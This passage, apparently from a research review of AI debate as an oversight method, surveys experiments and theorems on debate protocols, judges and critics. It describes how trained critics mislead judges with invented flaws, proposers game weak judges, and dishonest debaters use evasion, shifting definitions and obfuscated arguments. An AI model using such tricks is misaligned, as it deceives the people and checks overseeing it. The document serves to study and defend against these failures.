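The judges differed too. Flash Lite reasoned step by step, and its instructions warned that the critic would look for flaws even in a correct solution. The weakened version of Flash Lite was much easier to fool, as Llama 3.1 8B had been. But judge quality can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen critic also misled a judge as capable as itself.

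Speaking last does not fully explain how critics mislead the judge. In the main DeepMind experiment, the critic also spoke last, and the judge's MCC stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues see the critic's advantage as partly intended, because the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any objection the critic makes after reading it. Speaking last is probably most dangerous when the judge cannot check what the critic says, since nobody can correct the critic afterward.

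Neither group varied all of these features one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. Researchers could test this by running the DeepMind protocol on the easier problems, or by giving the Qwen critic a length limit and a judge that reasons for longer.

### Is it worth training the critic?

If training teaches critics to mislead, it might be safer to train only the proposer. The research group Arcadia Alignment examined this in 2026 using *best-of-n*, which imitates some effects of training by generating many responses and choosing the ones that score best.

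The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct. A stronger critic is one that picks the most damaging of several critiques, and a stronger proposer is one that picks the solution that best survives them.

The researchers did not have to draw new samples for each level of strength, because they could calculate the result. If a solution has rank *r* in a pool of *N*, with the highest rank the best, then the probability that it wins a best-of-*n* draw is

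(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The top solution of 50 has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and about an 18% chance when *n* is 10, so a larger *n* means more pressure to please the judge.

The problems came from LiveCodeBench (programming), miniF2F (formal proofs in the language Lean) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). Without a critic, the proposer competing for the judge's approval became less accurate on the programming and proof problems even as it won more often. Its accuracy on the puzzles rose by about 20 points. Adding an ordinary critic reduced judge hacking on the programming and proof problems. Making the critic stronger barely changed the proposer's accuracy.

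The critic also helped on the programming problems and puzzles compared with a proposer that had more room to think, but on the proofs the extra thinking worked better.

Arcadia Alignment calls the evidence on stronger critics inconclusive. The main analysis covered only 28 problems, and the calculations become noisier as the critic gets stronger, so a small benefit could easily go unnoticed. Even the ordinary critic misled the judge, without being trained to, because it had no private space to reason. It often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it.

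In preliminary experiments at DeepMind, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that a proposer trained against critics that did not learn did no better than with no critic. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The results may differ because best-of-n only selects from what a model would already write about a single problem, so it cannot discover a trick on one problem and reuse it on others. A proposer that trains for many steps can learn what a fixed critic always misses. In that case, the benefits of a critic that keeps learning may outweigh the flaws it picks up in training.

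Critics can invent flaws even when they have no opponent to beat. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used people's ratings of a model's critiques to train it to review code. So that some of the code had known flaws, they paid contractors to insert bugs and describe them. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist and made *nitpicks*, complaints too trivial to matter. The researchers warned that an invented bug could lead a person into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

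Critiques that covered more of the real bugs also tended to include more invented ones, so someone who wants a thorough critic has to accept some false alarms. People working with the model invented fewer bugs than the model did alone, and caught about as many real ones. The error rates are out of date because these were 2024 models, but the study is a useful comparison with the 2026 experiments because its critic produced invented and trivial objections without any reward for making a proposer lose. The constant-sum reward is therefore not the only source of such objections, though it gives a critic a reason to keep making them.

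### Are people easier to mislead than models?

Both training experiments used models as judges, and a trick that fools a small model might not fool a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, arguing assigned sides of questions about little-known facts in science and technology. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s constrained an existing market or only supported exploratory research. The judges chose an answer, read the debate and chose again.

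| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes were statistically significant for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma, but not for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemma, a small open model, ended up slightly below chance on questions it had mostly answered correctly at the start. A separate group of people read a consultancy instead of a debate. They became more confident, although their accuracy did not change significantly (it went from 51.3% to 48.8%).

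The difference between people and models is less clear-cut than the title suggests. The people started below chance, so they had a lot of room to improve, whereas the larger models probably knew many of the answers from their training data. Three of the four judges in the table were right more often before the debate than people were after it. Debate corrected more people, but GPT-5.2 was still the better judge of these questions.

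To make the starting points more equal, Carro and colleagues also gave models false beliefs about each topic in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps to a false belief may simply be following instructions, a reason that a person with a false belief doesn't have.

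Using more judges doesn't necessarily help either. Carro and colleagues had groups of judges discuss each debate before deciding. In groups of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. In groups that mixed different models and personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. Copies of one model probably share many of the same mistakes. The DeepMind method could have the same problem because it averages eight votes from the same judge. Averaging reduces random errors, but if a bluff generally works on that judge, it will still win most of the votes.

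People did better when they voted separately. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes after the debate and gave more weight to confident voters, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence was informative, since across the debates people who were at least 85% confident afterwards were right three quarters of the time.

None of these debaters had trained against the judges they were trying to persuade, so the study shows how people cope with a capable debater, but not with one that has learned over thousands of debates what people fall for. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can encourage answers that are convincing but factually flawed. Bold capitals may sway people less than they sway a small model, but a critic trained against people would not have to keep using them.

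## What if an honest debater cannot answer a misleading argument?

In the training experiments, the judges could often have caught a false objection by checking the proposer's work. Judging is harder when a debater knows that the other side's argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. That debater has nothing specific to say, so it looks like one that is stalling, and a rule that punishes non-answers will punish both. Researchers at OpenAI encountered this problem in 2020, after they had written rules against several simpler tricks.

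### Rules against evasion and misleading framing

In Barnes and colleagues' 2019 physics debates, the debaters understood the puzzle and the judge did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one. A typical puzzle asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts (it does not). The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target high so that the advantage of honesty would be obvious without statistics. The early free-form debates did not work reliably, even when able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

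One problem was evasion. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The other debater asked what that meant, and added a new question. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions were still open. The researchers therefore divided debates into rounds with fixed steps:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time, in at most 250 characters.
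2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection it has received.
4. The next round deals only with one of the challenged objections. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

Changing the subject no longer helps much under these rules, because the judge decides the whole debate on one narrow claim. To be cautious, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

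Dishonest debaters also used misleading framing. They broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but together suggested the wrong answer. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater only attacked this framing and never presented its own, so the new rules made both sides argue for their answers. A later rule added a question to each round about which answer that round's claims really support. The honest debater can take the debate to this question and explain why the implication is misleading.

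The researchers also added rules against two smaller tricks. A debater could keep returning to the same question, so it now loses part of its score when it chooses where the debate goes next. A debater could also overstate its confidence. If the honest probability of a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, a judge who picks the better forecast will prefer the overstatement 98% of the time. The researchers switched to a score that measures how much the outcome favours one forecast over the other. With a logarithmic score, the overstatement gains 0.02 points 98% of the time and loses 5.3 points the other 2%, so it loses on average.

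### Cross-examination

Shifting definitions were harder to stop. Defining an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters is difficult, and a debater could later claim to have meant whatever helped it answer an objection.

Suppose the dishonest debater says that when a floating ice cube melts, the water level falls because the cube takes up more room than the water it melts into. This claim about room is true of the whole cube, which partly sticks out of the water, but false of the part under water, which takes up just as much room as the melted ice. Only the part under water affects the level. The debater will say it meant the whole cube if the opponent attacks the claim, and the part under water if the opponent attacks the inference.

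*Cross-examination* forces the debater to settle on one meaning:

1. The organisers save a copy of the debater as it was when it made the claim.
2. Later, the opponent asks this copy whether it meant the whole cube or only the part under water.
3. The copy answers without knowing which part of the argument the debate has moved on to.
4. The opponent can quote the answer to the judge.

The copy has no information about which meaning the debater now needs. If it answers "the whole cube", the inference fails, and if it answers "the part under water", the claim is false. If it picks a meaning at random, the opponent can question other copies and show the judge that their answers differ. The debater therefore has to fix one meaning in advance, which gives the opponent a definite flaw to attack. Cross-examination still works if the opponent notices the ambiguity late, whereas Aristotle told answerers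 to point out ambiguities at once.

Unlike models, which are easy to copy, people cannot be copied, so Barnes and colleagues designed substitutes for copying that human debaters could use. One is played by two teams of two. Another, for two people, ends quickly if both follow the spirit of the rules but can take exponentially long if they do not. A losing player could therefore use a rule against ambiguity to stall.

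Cross-examination could also be unfair to an honest model. The rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If the model gives a muddled answer 5% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers is muddled (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Showing the judge all ten answers would make this selection harmless.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

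These rules assume that the honest debater can find the flaw once the other side has to stand still. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported in 2020 that this assumption often fails. They called the remaining problem *obfuscated arguments*. An argument of this kind has four features:

- Both debaters know that its conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps make it invalid.
- It is so large that checking steps at random would probably miss the flaws.
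- Neither debater knows where the flaws are.

Their example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Quick tests can show that a number like this has factors without finding them. The honest debater argues that RSA-2048 has factors by citing the result of such a test and giving a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it, so it has no factors.

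The trick is easier to follow with a smaller number, such as 8,051. It is not prime, so it must have a factor between 2 and its square root, which is about 89.7. The dishonest debater claims that no factor lies from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. The honest debater can try all 88 candidates and find that 83 divides 8,051, so the second claim is false. RSA-2048 has more than 10³⁰⁸ candidates, too many to try. Anyone who could always tell which half of the range contained a factor could find it by halving the range about a thousand times, but factoring this number is too hard for either debater.

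Splitting a problem in half does not help a debater who cannot tell which half is wrong. In Irving and colleagues' game about counting primes, Bob could always say which half Alice had miscounted, but only because the game assumed he could count the primes himself.

### Why the honest reply looks like a bluff

The honest debater can only reply, "One of these steps is wrong, but I cannot say which." The dishonest debater can make the same claim about the honest debater's proof that the test is reliable.

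Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge has time to check ten. If the objection is a bluff, all ten steps will be correct. If the objection is true and one step is flawed, all ten will still be correct 99% of the time. A judge who initially thought a bluff and a true objection equally likely, and who finds all ten steps correct, should therefore raise the estimated chance of a bluff only from 50% to 50.25%.

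No simple rule solves this problem. If the judge treats an objection that doesn't locate the flaw as a failure to answer, obfuscated arguments win. But if the judge accepts such objections, a dishonest debater can defeat any long argument with one sentence. Barnes and colleagues took the first approach. When a debate ended early, they told the judge to assume that the debaters had raised every obvious objection the judge would have accepted.

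The honest reply would also fail the test for legitimate refusals that was built from the older theories of argument, because the reply is open but does not point to anything the other side could repair. Those theories were generally designed for arguments short enough for someone to examine every step.

Barnes and Christiano do not think the factoring example would cause much trouble. The honest debater could explain that errors in the proof would be much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048. The judge could conclude that the proof is probably sound if nobody finds an error in it, but could conclude little from a failure to find the factors. They were more worried about cases where the difference between the arguments is less obvious, and they could construct such cases for all the physics questions they had been studying.

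A debater can construct a misleading argument by choosing a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim with further subclaims chosen in the same way. If the answer is wrong, about five of every ten such subclaims will be false, and the debater can build on them without knowing which ones they are.

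These arguments are hard to recognise by their length, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano present two honest arguments in which less than half of each contains around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single claim. If 30 independent claims are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 74%.

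Asking whether the argument is the real reason for the debater's belief doesn't help either. An expert often relies on experience and intuition, and has to construct a separate argument for a layperson. The gap Saunders and colleagues measured suggests that models can have the same difficulty.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw by searching, or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong. Theorists have since built protocols around each condition.

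### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the debaters must produce the full argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent can search all of it for an error, while the judge checks only a small part. For a legal contract, a person might read a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

The guarantee is strong. Suppose a debater argues that the answer to a question is yes. The protocol has *completeness* c and *soundness* s if

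- when the answer really is yes, the honest debater wins with probability at least c, whatever its opponent does
- when the answer is no, a dishonest debater wins with probability at most s, whatever it does.

Here c must be above one half and s below it. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins. This holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power, and the honest side needs only a little more computing power than solving the problem takes. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

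The protocol prevents obfuscation by requiring anyone who claims a large result to show the work. Someone who denies that 8,051 has factors must write out all 88 divisions, one of which will be wrong. For RSA-2048, the list would be too long to write out, so nobody could make the argument.

Doubly-efficient debate requires honest debaters to write everything out too. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to asking a programmer to document how and why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The requirement removes what made debate attractive, which was that the two sides could examine a small part of an enormous argument and leave the rest unwritten.

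Debate's designers intend the models to keep debating after training, without a human judge. Users would then trust an answer unless the opponent pointed out a flaw.

### Answering with probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate*, a 2025 protocol, lets a debater win without finding the flaw in a misleading argument. Alice, the *prover*, defends an answer, and Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely her claims are to be true.

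1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob gives a probability that it is right.
2. Alice splits her answer into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They split this subclaim in the same way, and continue until the judge can decide the remaining claim directly.

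In the last round, Alice's reward is

direction × (verdict − Bob's probability).

The direction is +1 if she said that Bob's probability was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The verdict is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not. Bob's reward is the negative of hers. Earlier rounds use the same formula but replace the human verdict with what Bob's probabilities for the subclaims imply about the claim those subclaims support.

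In the factoring example, Alice could divide the possible range of the smaller factor into ten intervals and claim that each contains no factor. Bob knows from the quick test that one of these claims is false, but not which one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose for simplicity that the judge can check an interval. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too high, she gains 0.9 points one time in ten and loses 0.1 points the other nine times, for an average of zero. She also averages zero if she says that 90% is too low. To average more than zero, she would have to know something about where the factor is.

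Bob also has to say that exactly one of the claims is false. If he treated the ten claims as independent, his probabilities would imply a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all were true. Alice could then earn a reward by pointing out that this contradicts his near-certainty that the number has a factor.

So the protocol can score "I cannot say which" as an answer. Alice has to find an error in Bob's probabilities, but Bob does not have to find the error in her argument. Similarly, a code reviewer who suspects that a long, tangled function contains a bug but cannot find it may ask for tests.

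Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that limits what she gains from wrong answers. Her average reward is at most a fixed amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. Bob needs more computing power than Alice to do this, and the theorem's bound on his computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With three subclaims the factor is 512, but with ten it is more than a billion. Bob's computation is therefore comparable to Alice's only if she splits each claim into a few parts.

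The proof also does not show how to train such a Bob. It constructs him with a procedure that repeatedly uses the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this procedure "cannot be run". The proof establishes that a suitable Bob exists, but researchers would need another way to find him.

### How robust does an argument have to be?

Bob's reply can also defeat a correct argument. Suppose Alice gives a correct argument that depends on all ten of its steps. Bob can falsely claim that exactly one step is wrong and give each step a 90% chance of being right. His estimate for each step is only ten percentage points too low, so Alice has little error to expose at any one of them.

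The protocol therefore needs Alice's argument to be *stable*. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every error rate ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim is answered incorrectly with probability at most ε. This must hold however the errors are related. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

For example, Alice claims that most of 60 studies show a drug works, and 40 of them do. At least ten of these 40 would have to be wrong to make her claim false, so ρ is 40/10 = 4. If each study has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, her conclusion has at most a 10% chance of being wrong. The argument with ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10, so the same error rate could make its conclusion wrong 25% of the time.

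The effect on Bob's incentives appears when Alice splits her answer twice. Suppose ρ = 4, so each round's rewards count four times as much as those of the round before. Alice starts with a reward of 1/64 if Bob agrees with her answer. Bob can avoid losing this amount to her by saying that her true answer is false, but he must then spread his lie over the subclaims to stay consistent.

| | Ten steps that must all be right | 40 favourable studies out of 60 |
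|---|---|---|
| Bob's error on each relevant claim after the first split | 10% | 25% |
| Bob's error on each relevant claim after the second split | 1% | 6.25% |
| Alice's reward if Bob lies | 0.010 | 0.0625 |
| Alice's reward if Bob tells the truth | 0.016 | 0.016 |

With the ten-step argument, Bob gives Alice less reward if he lies than if he tells the truth. With the studies, he loses about four times as much reward by lying as by telling the truth, because he cannot spread the error as thinly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument, whose subclaims she can all answer, earns at least her starting reward whatever Bob does.

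The first version of this theorem contained an error in its definition of stability. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the overall chance of error on each subclaim, as in the examples here, instead of the chance of error given the answers to other subclaims.

If Alice's argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even when it is true, because the protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from false ones. Debate therefore cannot settle some questions even when both debaters know the answer. This is a serious limitation for mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims formally in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

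### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) gives Bob a simpler job. Alice again splits her answer into subclaims, but now she states whether each is true. Bob can either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round. In the last round, a person checks the remaining claim, and Alice loses if she was wrong about it.

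Suppose Alice says that 40 of 60 studies support her conclusion, but the conclusion is false. At least ten of the 40 must then be wrong, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a wrong one. If she says that 50 of 99 studies support it, a single wrong study could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under a limit of ρ = 4, he can object to the second argument without knowing whether any study is wrong.

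The protocol measures sensitivity by *fractional block sensitivity*, which equals the ρ of the stability condition. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. For the 60 studies, each of the 40 favourable ones gets a weight of 1/10, so ρ is 4. Bob then picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to these weights.

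With d rounds of splitting, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and two rounds, this is 1/16. If the debate is run 72 times, Bob would catch a false answer at least once with probability above 99%, and a person would check at most 72 claims instead of all 3,600 (60 × 60). An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every time, so one loss is enough to reject her answer.

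The number of rounds matters as much as the sensitivity of each split. Alice could keep ρ at 2 by repeatedly halving the range of possible factors of RSA-2048. But she would need about a thousand rounds to reach single candidates, and Bob's chance of catching her could be as low as 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for every question, not only on average over many questions. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Alice chooses a strategy and Bob then has to find the right response to it (a *Stackelberg equilibrium*). Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice, so that he can keep up. A dominant strategy should be easier to train because the best way to play does not depend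 on the opponent.

The protocol is also *instance-optimal*. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at every split, any protocol that can only ask people questions and see their answers needs human judgments at least in proportion to ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, such a protocol needs at least 13 judgments to be right 90% of the time. To do better, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgments.

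Removing the opponent does not avoid this limit in general. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes protocols in which a single model proves its answer to the judge. These protocols work when the computation can tolerate some wrong judgments, or when the judgments follow a special algebraic pattern, which human opinions seem unlikely to do.

The October protocol largely solves the problem of the bluff for honest debaters. The judge has to trust Bob when he says "one of these steps is wrong", but anyone can check his objection that an argument is too sensitive by repeating the calculation. However, Alice loses if the only argument she can find is too sensitive, even if it is correct.

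### What the theorems assume, and what trained models may do

| Protocol | Judge | Players |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Judges individual steps correctly, apart from random variation | The honest player can write out and check the whole argument, and can predict the judge's answers |
| Prover-estimator debate | Decides the last claim correctly | Alice can answer every subclaim of a stable argument. Bob can draw on Alice's abilities and adapts to her strategy |
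| October 2026 protocol | Decides the last claim correctly | Alice can answer every subclaim of an argument with low sensitivity. Bob only calculates and picks at random |

All three theorems treat human judgments on small enough questions as the standard of truth, so they do not help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. The experiments on judge hacking suggest that trained models will look for such mistakes. In the last two protocols, Alice writes the subclaims, so training could teach her to word false ones in a way that the judge tends to accept, and Bob could lose even if he picks the right subclaim.

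The last two protocols also need Alice to know a great deal. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, the prover-estimator theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers only if she has a stable argument on all but at most one question in 6,400 and can answer the subclaims on all but at most one in 6,400. Current models probably fall far short of this on open-ended questions, although a theorem's conditions can be stricter than necessary in practice.

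Prover-estimator debate assumes that Bob can use whatever Alice knows. That assumption is plausible when one model plays both roles, but less so if Alice is a stronger model or learns something in training that Bob does not. The October protocol depends less on Bob's knowledge. An ordinary program could do his calculation and make the random choice, so he would have no opportunity to withhold objections. But someone would still have to check that the subclaims support the conclusion in the way Alice says. This is straightforward when she counts studies, but much harder for most arguments in ordinary language.

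The theorems also assume that players look for the best strategy, so the safety case based on debate needs exploration guarantees. But even players who try to win may not learn the right answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from verdicts.

In one example, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round. The proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. One argument always leads the judge to the right answer, but the debaters do not know which one. If the proposer uses the other argument, the judge believes whatever the opponent says. If the opponent always agrees with the proposer, there is at least a one in four chance that the proposer gets stuck on the wrong answer, because it keeps winning and has no reason to change. If the opponent always disagrees, the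 proposer loses only 1.5 times on average before it finds the right answer and argument.

An opponent that only tries to limit its worst-case losses has no reason to disagree, because in the worst case the proposer has an unbeatable argument and the opponent loses whatever it says. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses that the opponent could have avoided, which they call its *regret*. Under this objective, an opponent does well by always disagreeing and badly by always agreeing.

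Minimising regret does not solve every problem. Lechner and colleagues constructed another case in which opposed debaters who minimise regret can get half of all questions wrong, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. These examples are artificial, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

Lechner and colleagues also studied judges who sometimes make mistakes. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the right answer after each guess, and if a small share of that feedback is wrong, the learner eventually makes a similar share of mistakes. Judge errors can cause many more mistakes in learning from debate, even when the debaters cooperate. If the debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. When d = 10, a judge who is wrong in a few percent of debates could therefore cause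 many times that share of wrong answers.

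## Should models be assigned a side, choose one, or work together?

In Lechner and colleagues' artificial examples, opposition works better in one case and cooperation in another. Some researchers working with language models assign each model a side, some let models choose, and some ask them to settle the question together. Each design encourages different kinds of withholding and gaming.

| Design | Withholding it invites | Gaming it invites |
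|---|---|---|
| Assigned sides | The model with the wrong answer gives up, or never admits that its opponent is right | Misleading arguments for an answer the model would not have chosen |
| Chosen sides | The critic agrees too readily and leaves a flaw unmentioned | A confident case for a wrong answer that nobody has to oppose |
| Cooperation | A model abandons a correct answer to reach agreement | Both models settle on whatever the judge will accept |

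### Assigned sides: every answer meets an opponent

If a model gets a question wrong and two copies of it can choose which answer to defend, both will probably defend the wrong answer, and the judge will hear no objection. If the experimenters assign the copies opposite sides, one has to look for problems with that answer.

Khan and colleagues tested debates with assigned sides, using questions about stories that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine.

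| Protocol | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers also made the arguments more persuasive by generating several and selecting the most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, so more persuasive arguments helped judges only when the right answer had a defender. When human judges still got a debate wrong, it was most often because the argument for the right answer was weak, usually with badly chosen quotations.

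Debate can also help people who already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and mostly weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But on text questions where no article was hidden from the judge, debate was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. It helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no reliable difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 and made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, worse. On questions with a hidden article, judges did best when they could read it themselves. Some of the benefit that Khan and colleagues measured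 therefore probably came from the debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from their arguing about it.

### A weak baseline

Consultancy is easy to beat if the experimenters assign the consultant a false answer half the time, because a judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time. On the text questions without a hidden article, Kenton and colleagues found that their consultant would have chosen the right answer 84% of the time, so the same judge would score 84% if the consultant could choose. The researchers acknowledge that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

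They also compared open consultancy with *open debate*, in which one debater chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it. Judges noticed a wrong choice much more often in open debate than in open consultancy, but they did somewhat worse when the choice was right, because they sometimes believed the opponent.

Which of these matters more depends on how the verdicts will be used. The table uses invented numbers for a model that chooses the right answer 84% of the time.

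| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| Open debate | 85% | 50% | 79% |

For getting correct answers, consultancy works slightly better than debate, and trusting the model without a judge works better still. But training works by rewarding right answers more than wrong ones. Right answers are accepted more often than wrong ones by 5 points in consultancy and 35 points in debate, so debate gives a much clearer training signal.

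*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argues that people can let even a scheming model choose its side, as long as they train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. This works if the most convincing answer is usually the true one. Akbir Khan objected that this assumption may hold in debate but has no basis in consultancy, because non-expert judges struggle to tell truth from lies. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge would accept either argument if shown it alone, but could choose only one if shown both.

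Assigning opposite sides does not make the contest even, though. An earlier study by Carro and colleagues, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), found that models argue more persuasively for the side they believe. This helps the judge when the models' belief is true. But if both debaters are copies of a model with a false belief, the copy that has to defend the truth is likely to be less persuasive.

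### Letting the critic agree

Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer rather than requiring it to oppose. Both models can therefore win or both can lose when the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles.

The researchers scored the judge with *macro-F1*, which, like the Matthews correlation coefficient, exposes a judge that accepts nearly everything. It is the average of two scores:

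- F1 for right solutions = 2 × right solutions accepted / (all solutions accepted + all right solutions)
- F1 for wrong solutions = 2 × wrong solutions rejected / (all solutions rejected + all wrong solutions)

If 75 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.86 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. A judge that accepts 65 of the right solutions and 10 of the wrong ones is correct 80% of the time, and its macro-F1 is 0.73.

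The next table shows how much debate improved macro-F1 over open consultancy, in percentage points, and how often the judge did some checking of its own when it reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
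| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are not statistically significant. The gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in the three successful pairings and failed in the others. One was that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than a judge that read only the solution, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pairing was better by less than a point. It was not enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, because this was true in all five pairings.

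The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The gpt-oss judge usually did its own checking in consultancies, but when a critic was present it mostly summarised what the critic had said. Adding a critic seems to have made this judge check less.

There were only five pairings, and both conditions held or failed together in each, so we can't tell whether each condition is necessary. The checking rates also leave out wrong verdicts, so they don't show how judges behave when the critic misleads them. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) reported some evidence on this. The judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions explain part of the drop, but the researchers suspected that the judge was mostly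 accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. If so, the critic's ability may matter much more than the judge's checking.

In the successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions (a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points) without rejecting many more right ones. When the critics made mistakes, they usually endorsed a wrong solution rather than inventing an objection. A critic allowed to agree therefore produces fewer spurious critiques than the trained critics rewarded only for attacking, but it lets more flaws pass. However, none of the critics allowed to agree had been trained with a reward, and a reward could change which mistake they make.

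Letting the models reply to each other added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. Leaving out the replies also gives the models no time to stall.

### Is this still debate?

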